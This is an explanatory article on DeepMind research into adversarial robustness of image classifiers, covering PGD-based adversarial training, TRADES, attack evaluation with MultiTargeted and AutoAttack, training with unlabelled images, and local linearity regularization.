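# Pushmeet Kohli's research on adversarial training and robust learning

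## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist whose teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked between 2018 and 2021 on image classifiers that keep working when an adversary slightly alters the picture. Someone who knows an ordinary classifier's model can shift the colours of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier will mislabel the altered copy, often with high confidence, even if it labelled the original correctly. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches at every training step for altered images that raise the model's loss (the number that measures how wrong its predictions are), and the model learns from those images. Three papers, each with Kohli as the last of several authors, describe attempts to improve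 adversarial training through more data, a different loss and larger scale.

The papers belong to a wider programme, which Kohli and three colleagues described in a March 2019 DeepMind post, *Towards Robust and Verified AI*. They divided the work into testing (searching for inputs on which a system fails), training (building systems that meet a specification) and formal verification (proving that no input makes the system fail). On the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, Kohli argued that robustness is part of building an AI system rather than an extra. He later led DeepMind's science research as a vice president.

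### Why tiny changes add up

A claim of robustness requires a threat model, which specifies the adversary's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. In this research, the adversary tries to cause any wrong label and knows the whole model, including its weights. A perturbation budget ε limits how much it can change the input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, the adversary can change every colour value of every pixel at once, but each by at most ε.

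Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, or ImageNet, with more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted both in *RobustBench* (2020), the field's public leaderboard. Changes this small should leave an image's true label the same. Real attackers are not bound by these limits, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

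A linear classifier shows how eight steps out of 255 can be enough. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. The adversary raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.0003, but all 3,072 push the same way:

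3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Reversing the signs lowers an image's score from +0.5 to −0.46, which changes its class. If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that deep networks fail for this reason, being "too linear" to resist. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same arithmetic to a network. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find which direction of change in each value raises the loss, then moves every value by ε in that direction. One network they tested misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described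 the linear explanation as "generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported measurements on real networks that count against it. Images and their FGSM versions lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The worked case explains why a large number of inputs helps the attacker, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

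### The min-max objective and PGD

Adversarial training took its standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L on images x with labels y. They let an adversary move first:

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation δ within the budget, the outer minimum is the training of the network, and E is the average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

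1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat from the second step.

The training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

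Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, and the steps must run in sequence because each starts where the previous one ended. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per batch, so adding seven attack steps takes roughly eight times the computation.

Training with a single FGSM step would take far less computation than PGD, but it failed with large perturbation budgets. The networks learned the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Taking more steps seemed to give dependable results. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone.

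Robustness also required larger networks. Small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image. A network with layers ten times as wide did learn, but it classified only 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the errors a model makes under attack into two parts. The first is the ordinary error on unaltered images. The second, the boundary error, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where a permitted change can make the model misclassify them.

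An artificial example shows how far ordinary accuracy and robustness can conflict. A line is cut into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but an adversary can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an adversary.

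Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the original image and x′ is any image within the budget around it. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the prediction under perturbation and does not use the true label y. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. With 1/λ = 1, a WRN-34-10 (a Wide ResNet, the usual image network in this research, with 34 layers and ten times the standard width) reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. With 1/λ = 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%. The inner search still takes PGD steps (ten on CIFAR-10), and Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training usually slows training more than tenfold.

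### Why reported robustness errs on the high side

The figure of 56.61% depends on the attack as much as on the model. The same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. An altered image that fools the model proves that it fails within the budget, but if an attack finds no such image, a better one still might. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which Croce and colleagues note is NP-hard to compute even for single-layer networks.

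The bound can be very loose when a model has obfuscated gradients, a problem also called gradient masking. PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss. A defence can spoil that gradient with an operation that has no useful derivative, with random noise, or with a computation so long that the gradient vanishes before it reaches the input. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, and misses adversarial examples that still exist.

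*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), from Kohli's group, distinguishes true adversarial risk from surrogate risk. The true risk is the average loss at the worst input near each image. The surrogate risk, which papers report, is the average loss at the input that one particular attack finds. The true risk is never lower than the surrogate, and the paper calls the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence can score well by lowering the true risk or by raising its obscurity, and readers can't tell which from the published number.

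To tell the cases apart, the team needed an attack that works without gradients, so they used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. It adds a small random pattern of positive and negative values to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the model's outputs at the two points. The difference shows whether that direction helps the attack. Averaging over a large batch of patterns (8,192 in their settings) gives an estimated gradient, which the attack uses to step and project as PGD does. Because the two points are a finite distance apart, the method can cross flat or jagged spots where an exact gradient is useless.

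Only two of the four defences they broke required SPSA. Gradient attacks broke the other two once the attacker targeted the complete system rather than a stand-in.

| Defence | Test bed | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the image | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression before classification | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
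| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over the random choices |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through denoiser and classifier together |

The denoiser and random resizing had come first and second in a NIPS defence competition in which attackers did not know which defence they faced. The PixelDefend figure is the roughest, since it is based on the team's own variant of the method and on 100 images, while the others are based on 1,000.

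The team's network, adversarially trained with the Mądry method, kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this "far from conclusive", but it was a reason to build on adversarial training when rival defences were failing.

### MultiTargeted

Even without obfuscation, PGD can miss adversarial perturbations because of the loss it maximizes. Several of the same researchers studied this problem the following year in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019). A common choice is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Its gradient favors whichever wrong class scores highest at the current point, even if no allowed perturbation can make that class outscore the correct one.

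Their toy example has one input value and three classes, with class 0 correct. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but it stays below that of class 0 up to the edge of the perturbation budget. Moving left raises the score of class 2, which overtakes class 0 near the other edge. PGD moves right or left depending on its random start, so one attempt has a 50% chance of success and two have a 75% chance. MultiTargeted gives each wrong class its own loss, that class's score minus the correct one, and runs PGD on each in turn. The run for class 2 moves left from any starting point, so two attempts always suffice.

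For a model that behaves linearly within the perturbation budget, Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack with one run per wrong class. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD, which uses a single loss, succeeded 96.16% of the time with the same number of runs. Its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so the single loss works worst on them.

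Deep networks are not linear, but those adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 are nearly linear close to the test images, and MultiTargeted outperformed earlier attacks on them. MadryLab, Mądry's group at MIT, runs a public leaderboard for attacks on its own CIFAR-10 model. The best earlier attack, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, had reduced that model's accuracy to 44.51%. MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%, and a version that also included the margin loss reduced it to 44.03%. On the TRADES leaderboard, the model's accuracy fell from 53.44% to 53.07%. The TRADES paper had reported more than 56%. MadryLab's model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, behaves much less linearly, and ordinary PGD with many restarts did slightly better against it than MultiTargeted.

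A stronger attack can also change the ranking of models. Gowal and colleagues compared two networks on ImageNet under untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. The network with special denoising layers looked more robust than the standard one under regular PGD, but the two did equally well under the stronger MultiTargeted attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers could still choose their own attacks and settings, and a badly tuned attack flatters the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the choice. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

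- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio, a loss that divides the gap between two class scores by the spread among the top scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, much as MultiTargeted does.
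- A targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

The second loss deals with a form of obfuscation that is easy to miss. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it makes the model so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. The second loss divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels the constant. One published CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against the first attack in the list and 41.16% against the second.

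Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models that had no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. On the two leaderboard models, it gave almost the same robust accuracy as MultiTargeted, although a different team had built it from different parts.

| Attack | Run by | MadryLab model | TRADES model |
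|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PGD, 180 restarts of 1,000 steps | Gowal and colleagues | 44.51% | 53.70% |
| MultiTargeted | Gowal and colleagues | 44.05% | 53.07% |
| MultiTargeted with margin loss | Gowal and colleagues | 44.03% | 53.07% |
| AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | 44.04% | 53.08% |

The results agree to within 0.01 points, which suggests that further attacks of this kind would reveal few additional weaknesses in these two models, though other kinds of attack might reveal more.

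RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with randomness in their predictions, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every input, because no standard attack measures the robustness of such models reliably. JPEG compression, random resizing and PixelDefend would each break one of these rules. An entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, which let the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. They list entries without weights only temporarily and mark them as unverified. The leaderboard shows which models used extra training data, since that gives a clear advantage.

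Carlini and colleagues insist that a defence must be tested against attacks designed specifically for it, because standard attacks have been shown to work only on older defences. RobustBench therefore has a second column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, and this number sometimes comes from DeepMind's combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. The software also raises a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient obfuscation. One model that triggered the warning had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it further to 7.40%.

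## Training on images without labels

Adversarially trained networks learn to resist attacks on their training images, but they lose much of that resistance on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 until it classified essentially every training image correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but 47% under attack. They suggested that CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, may be too small for robust training. Human labels are the expensive part of a larger dataset, so Kohli's group asked whether the extra images need them.

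### How much data robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues based their argument on a simple model with two classes in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the data point is y·θ* plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ* has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

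One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner uses w = y·x as its weights, classifies new points by the sign of their dot product with w, and errs at most 1% of the time. For robustness within a budget ε, averaging y·x over roughly ε²√d labelled examples is enough. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

The gap comes from noise in the weights. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1. With weights from one training example, a new point scores about 10,000 in favour of its true class, with a spread of about 2,550, so mistakes are rare. An adversary with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise inflates that sum to about 40,700, so the reduction can reach about 10,200, which is more than the typical score. Averaging 25 examples leaves the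 typical score at 10,000 but cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1, and the adversary can then lower the score by only about 2,900.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, so rounding each value undoes the perturbation, and one example is enough for robustness too. Rounding also helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

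### Splitting the risk

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, started from a decomposition much like the one behind TRADES. If ℓ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, then

adversarial risk ≤ E( ℓ(f(x), y) ) + E( max over x′ of ℓ(f(x′), f(x)) )

Only the first term, the classification loss, needs the true label y. The second, the smoothness loss, can be computed on any image without its label, as in TRADES. The smoothness loss also matters more, because attacks lower the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about 41 points, while errors on unaltered images account for about 13.

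Unsupervised adversarial training (UAT) comes in two basic forms. With online targets (UAT-OT), the current model's prediction on the clean image serves as the target for the altered one:

L_OT = E( max over x′ of D(p̂(x), p(x′)) )

Here p(x′) is the model's distribution over classes, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, and p̂ is the distribution given by a frozen copy of the current weights. When the team did not freeze the target and gave the unlabelled images no other target, the network learned to assign equal probability to every class on those images, which made its predictions perfectly stable but useless.

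With fixed targets (UAT-FT), a base classifier first learns from the labelled images by ordinary training. It then assigns a pseudo-label ŷ to each unlabelled image, and standard adversarial training follows:

L_FT = E( max over x′ of cross-entropy(ŷ(x), p(x′)) )

UAT++ adds the two terms, with a weight of 5 on the online term, and applies them to both labelled and unlabelled images. It uses the same altered image for both terms to save computation.

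### Why imperfect labels can be enough

Uesato and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model, one labelled example plus about ε²√d unlabelled ones gives a robust error of at most 1%. The fully labelled case needs the same number of examples, up to a constant factor. Their method builds a base classifier from the single labelled example, uses it to label the other points, and averages ŷ·x to get the final weights.

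Suppose 90% of the pseudo-labels are right. The correct ones contribute 0.9·θ* to the average and the wrong ones contribute −0.1·θ*, which leaves 0.8·θ*. Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change the classifier's decisions, and the noise keeps averaging out as points are added. The actual proof is harder because each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own point.

The proof also relies on a base classifier that is more than 99% accurate. A single label is enough to train one only because the theorem caps the noise at d^(1/4)/32. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar theorem at the same time in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, but their base classifier may misclassify up to a third of the points. They also found that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled points belongs to either class, the total number needed grows by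 a factor of 1/α².

### Tests with few labels

Uesato and colleagues tested this on real images by hiding most of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cut from street photographs. The budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.5/255) for SVHN. They compared UAT++ with the best method that used only the few labelled images, and with a model that had all the labels.

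| Dataset | Few labels, no other images | Few labels plus unlabelled images (UAT++) | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled images | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels and 60,000 unlabelled images | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

The paper reports that UAT++ achieves over 95% of the improvement that true labels would bring, with 97.6% for CIFAR-10 and 97.9% for SVHN. Its table supports slightly lower percentages, though the main finding still holds. On CIFAR-10 the unlabelled images added 21.6 of a possible 23.0 points, or 94%, and on SVHN they added 18.4 of 20.2, or 91%. The published percentages match the ratios of the final accuracies (54.1 to 55.5 and 84.4 to 86.2) to within rounding. By that measure, a method that ignored the unlabelled images would score 59% on CIFAR-10.

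These accuracies come from a 20-step gradient attack, so the absolute levels are probably several points too high. The gain shrinks with fewer labels. UAT++ reached 51.9% with 2,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

### How wrong the pseudo-labels can be

A separate experiment varied the quality of the pseudo-labels. The team trained base classifiers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Each classifier then labelled 16,000 other images, and the team used UAT-FT to train on those together with 4,000 correctly labelled ones.

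Robust accuracy hardly changed while the label error rate stayed between 7% and 23%. At 48%, the model still beat the purely supervised baselines by 6.3 points. Random label errors did even less damage, lowering robust accuracy by less than ten points when half the labels were wrong.

Ordinary training on the same pseudo-labels was much more sensitive to label errors, and clean accuracy dropped 0.78 points for every additional point of error. Uesato and colleagues infer that the unlabelled images mostly improve smoothness. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" teaches the network the wrong class, but can still teach it to give the same answer for every allowed perturbation of that picture.

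### 80 Million Tiny Images

In those tests, the unlabelled images came from the same hand-picked dataset as the labelled ones. The team then used a more realistic source, 80 Million Tiny Images, whose makers had searched for about 75,000 words on search engines and scraped the resulting images at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labelled subset of that collection.

Uesato and colleagues kept images whose search word matched a CIFAR-10 class and removed near-duplicates of the test set. An earlier version of the paper removed only exact duplicates, and its robust accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 then ranked the remaining images, and the researchers kept the 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 most confident ones per class. These scraped images improved robustness less than CIFAR-10 images did. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 scraped images, UAT++ reached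 48.6% robust accuracy, compared with 54.1% when the unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10.

For its main result, the team trained on the scraped images together with all the CIFAR-10 labels. Robust accuracy against MultiTargeted, the team's strongest attack, was 56.30%, compared with 52.58% for TRADES.

| Model | Extra images | Depth | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
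| TRADES | none | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 70 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

Only 0.77 of the 3.72 points gained appeared at 34 layers, the depth of the TRADES network. The other 2.95 came with the move to 106 layers. The equal-depth comparison is slightly unfair to UAT++, whose networks had a width multiplier of 8, against 10 for TRADES. The team reasonably used deeper networks because the networks had begun to underfit the larger training set. But they trained no deep network without the extra images, so we can't tell from their table how much of the gain depth alone would have produced. The weaker attack overstated the gain at depth 34, putting it at 5.07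 points.

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of images that don't resemble CIFAR-10. After the search-word filter, about a million candidates were dogs but only some 50,000 were deer or frogs, and the team filled classes that ran short with random duplicates. Irrelevant images may not be the whole explanation, though, because Carmon and colleagues trained a smaller network with 500,000 random images from the same collection and found that they barely helped but did no harm.

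The collection is no longer available. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) reported that Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, had found racist and misogynistic labels in it. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images under a single racial slur, as well as pornographic photographs taken without consent. The creators, at MIT and New York University, withdrew the dataset at the end of June 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said the images were too many and too small for people to check by hand. Later teams have often trained on generated images instead.

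### The same idea at Stanford

Carmon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, provided the control that UAT lacked. Their method, robust self-training, also begins with an ordinary classifier that assigns pseudo-labels. Their classifier was 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. The method then applies the TRADES loss to labelled and pseudo-labelled images together. The main difference is that UAT++ also computes the ordinary classification loss on the altered image.

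They selected their 500,000 pictures with a classifier instead of search words. It was trained to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class for everything else in the collection, and they kept the 50,000 pictures it classified most confidently in each of the ten classes. Many of the pictures classified as frogs or deer showed neither animal. Even so, a WRN-28-10 trained with the extra pictures reached 62.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack and 89.7% clean accuracy. Under the same attack, the same architecture reached 54.1% without the extra pictures, and the published TRADES model, which is deeper, reached 55.4%. The unlabelled pictures therefore added roughly eight points, which shows that the drop Uesato and colleagues saw with half a million images was not inevitable.

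Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra data improves robust accuracy only when combined with adversarial training. On SVHN, with a budget of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues reached 75.3% robust accuracy using 73,000 labelled images. Adding another 531,000 images raised it to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. Pseudo-labels thus gave 96% of the improvement that true labels did, similar to the figure in the UAT paper, but the base classifier here was trained on many more labels.

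The two teams' best models scored within about a point of each other under the 20-step attack that both papers used. The gap is larger under AutoAttack, with RobustBench listing robust accuracy of 59.53% for the Carmon model and 56.03% for the UAT model. The UAT figure is only 0.27 points below the UAT paper's MultiTargeted result, so that result has held up well.

The leaderboard lists both models as WRN-28-10, which is probably a mistake for UAT, because the listed clean accuracy of 86.46% exactly matches that of the 106-layer network the team released. If so, the UAT model trails by 3.5 points despite having almost four times as many layers. The two methods differ in loss, image selection, batch size and network, and Carmon and colleagues concluded that these results don't show which loss works better.

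### When labels are very few

Kohli and several colleagues returned to the question in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang et al., 2021). They found that the performance of pseudo-labelling "catastrophically drops" as labels become scarce, and wrote that this calls the theoretical insights of the 2019 paper into question.

Their alternative, BYORL (Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents), learns without any labels at first. It builds on BYOL, a method that trains one network to predict how a second network represents a differently cropped and recoloured version of the same picture. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. BYORL adds an adversary:

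1. Make two random versions, v and v′, of one image.
2. Run PGD on v to find the permitted change that makes the first network's prediction agree least with the second network's representation of v′.
3. Update the first network so that the two agree in spite of the change.

Only the last step uses labels, to train a linear classifier that predicts classes from the finished representation. This classifier hardly needs adversarial training. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 77.09% with ordinary training and 77.61% with adversarial training. But the representation must be trained against a strong adversary, and with five PGD steps instead of the usual 40, robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm was 1.05%.

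BYORL did best under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) rather than the change to each colour value. With 500 CIFAR-10 labels and a limit of 128/255, it reached 65.43% robust accuracy using only CIFAR-10 images and 75.50% with 500,000 additional pictures. The best earlier model, trained with all the labels, reached 72.91%. But the 75.50% result depended indirectly on many more than 500 labels, because Carmon and colleagues had selected the additional pictures using a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

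Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT with few labels, but a few points less accurate with many. BYORL reached 52.75% robust accuracy with every label and the extra images. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it had 31.57% robust accuracy with 1% of the labels and 45.44% with all of them. Across the experiments, BYORL with 500 labels matched or beat pseudo-labelling with 5,000 to 10,000 labels.

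This collapse is consistent with the earlier label-noise experiment, even though a base classifier trained on 500 images and wrong 48% of the time still produced a useful model there. That model also had 4,000 correct labels to train on, while the model in the 2021 comparison had only the 500. The earlier model was also judged against a low baseline of about 32.5%, which it beat by 6.3 points. Its robust accuracy was therefore about 39%, far below the 54.1% that UAT++ reached with better pseudo-labels, so accuracy had already fallen steeply with the noisiest labels in that experiment.

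The theorem still holds, but its conditions differ greatly from those of CIFAR-10 with 500 labels. In the Gaussian model, one label gives a base classifier with 99% accuracy, while 500 labels gave about 52% on real images. The Gaussian learner also only averages, so it cannot reproduce the pattern of its base classifier's mistakes, whereas a deep network can. Uesato and colleagues expected ordinary training on a very large pseudo-labelled set to recover the base classifier, including its errors.

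Gowal and colleagues also tested pseudo-labelling in a fairly weak form. They used UAT-FT without the online term, which does not depend on pseudo-labels, and trained their base classifier on the labelled images alone. Carmon and colleagues had already noted that standard semi-supervised methods, which also train the base classifier on unlabelled images, would probably give much better pseudo-labels when true labels are scarce.

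## Making the loss locally linear

Unlabelled images add computation to adversarial training, because each one needs its own PGD search every time the network trains on it. The simplest way to reduce this computation is to take fewer PGD steps. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested how few steps are enough. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and attacked each network with MultiTargeted.

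| PGD steps in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.91% | 46.03% | 46.14% |
| Clean accuracy | 84.42% | 83.67% | 87.70% | 87.20% | 86.78% |

Training with one or two attack steps gave no robustness, while four steps gave nearly as much as sixteen. The team then examined the loss around individual images. It was jagged after training with one or two steps, a case of gradient obfuscation, but nearly linear after training with four or more. If longer attacks help by making the loss more linear, a penalty might do so directly, allowing training to use fewer attack steps. The team called this penalty the local linearity regularizer (LLR).

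### Measuring linearity

Let L(x) be the network's loss on an image x with its true label. The gradient ∇L(x) predicts that a perturbation δ will change the loss by δ·∇L(x). The error of that prediction is

g(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

and the local linearity measure γ is the largest value of g(δ) within the budget. It was of the order of 10 in the networks trained with one or two PGD steps and of the order of 0.1 in those trained with four or more.

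A small γ limits what an attack can do, because for every permitted δ

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ

The proof takes two lines. Adding and subtracting the predicted change gives

L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ·∇L(x) + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is at most γ. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, called this analysis trivial but found the claims well supported by the experiments. The bound doesn't certify a trained network, because γ is found by a gradient search, which can miss the worst point.

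Suppose the loss for a single input value is 0.5 + 2δ + 30δ², with |δ| at most 0.1. The slope at the original input is 2, so the linear term is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The linear prediction leaves out 30δ², which is at most 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, so γ = 0.3. The bound on the change in loss is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which the loss reaches at δ = 0.1, where it rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

At the other edge, δ = −0.1, the loss is only 0.6. The loss is lowest near δ = −0.033, and PGD climbs away from that point on whichever side it starts. A third of random starts lie to the left of it, so they end at a loss of 0.6 instead of 1.0. Without the curved part, every start would lead to the right-hand edge, where the loss is highest.

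### The penalty and the algorithm

LLR adds both parts of the bound to the ordinary loss:

L(x) + λ·γ + μ·|δ*·∇L(x)|

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is worst, and λ and μ are weights that the team tuned for each dataset. The last term matters because a steep but perfectly straight loss has γ = 0 and is still easy to attack. Training repeats these steps for each batch:

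1. Compute the loss on the unaltered images and its gradient with respect to the input.
2. Start from a random δ within the budget.
3. Move δ in the direction that increases the prediction error g, then pull it back inside the budget.
4. Repeat the third step a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the two penalties at the final δ, add them to the loss on the unaltered images, and update the weights.

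The search works like PGD, except that it maximises g instead of the loss.

Under some conditions γ suffices without the last term. For the cross-entropy loss, Qin and colleagues proved that

|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √( (2/p)·(γ + e) )

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If the network is fairly confident in the right answer and e is negligible, pushing γ towards zero also pushes the gradient term towards zero. The square root makes this slow, since γ must fall a hundredfold for the limit to fall tenfold.

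The extra term improved robust accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-8 reached 49.38% with γ alone and 51.13% with both penalties. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 41.3% to 47.0%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The team retrained the competing methods on the same network, a WRN-40-8, and ran every attack on all 10,000 test images. The weaker attack in the table is PGD with a single margin loss.

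| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR scored 2.28 points higher than the retrained TRADES model. It scored only 0.23 points higher than the published TRADES model, a WRN-34-10 with 52.58% accuracy under the same attack, and that difference is well within the sampling error of about half a point. Qin and colleagues accordingly wrote that they had matched the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

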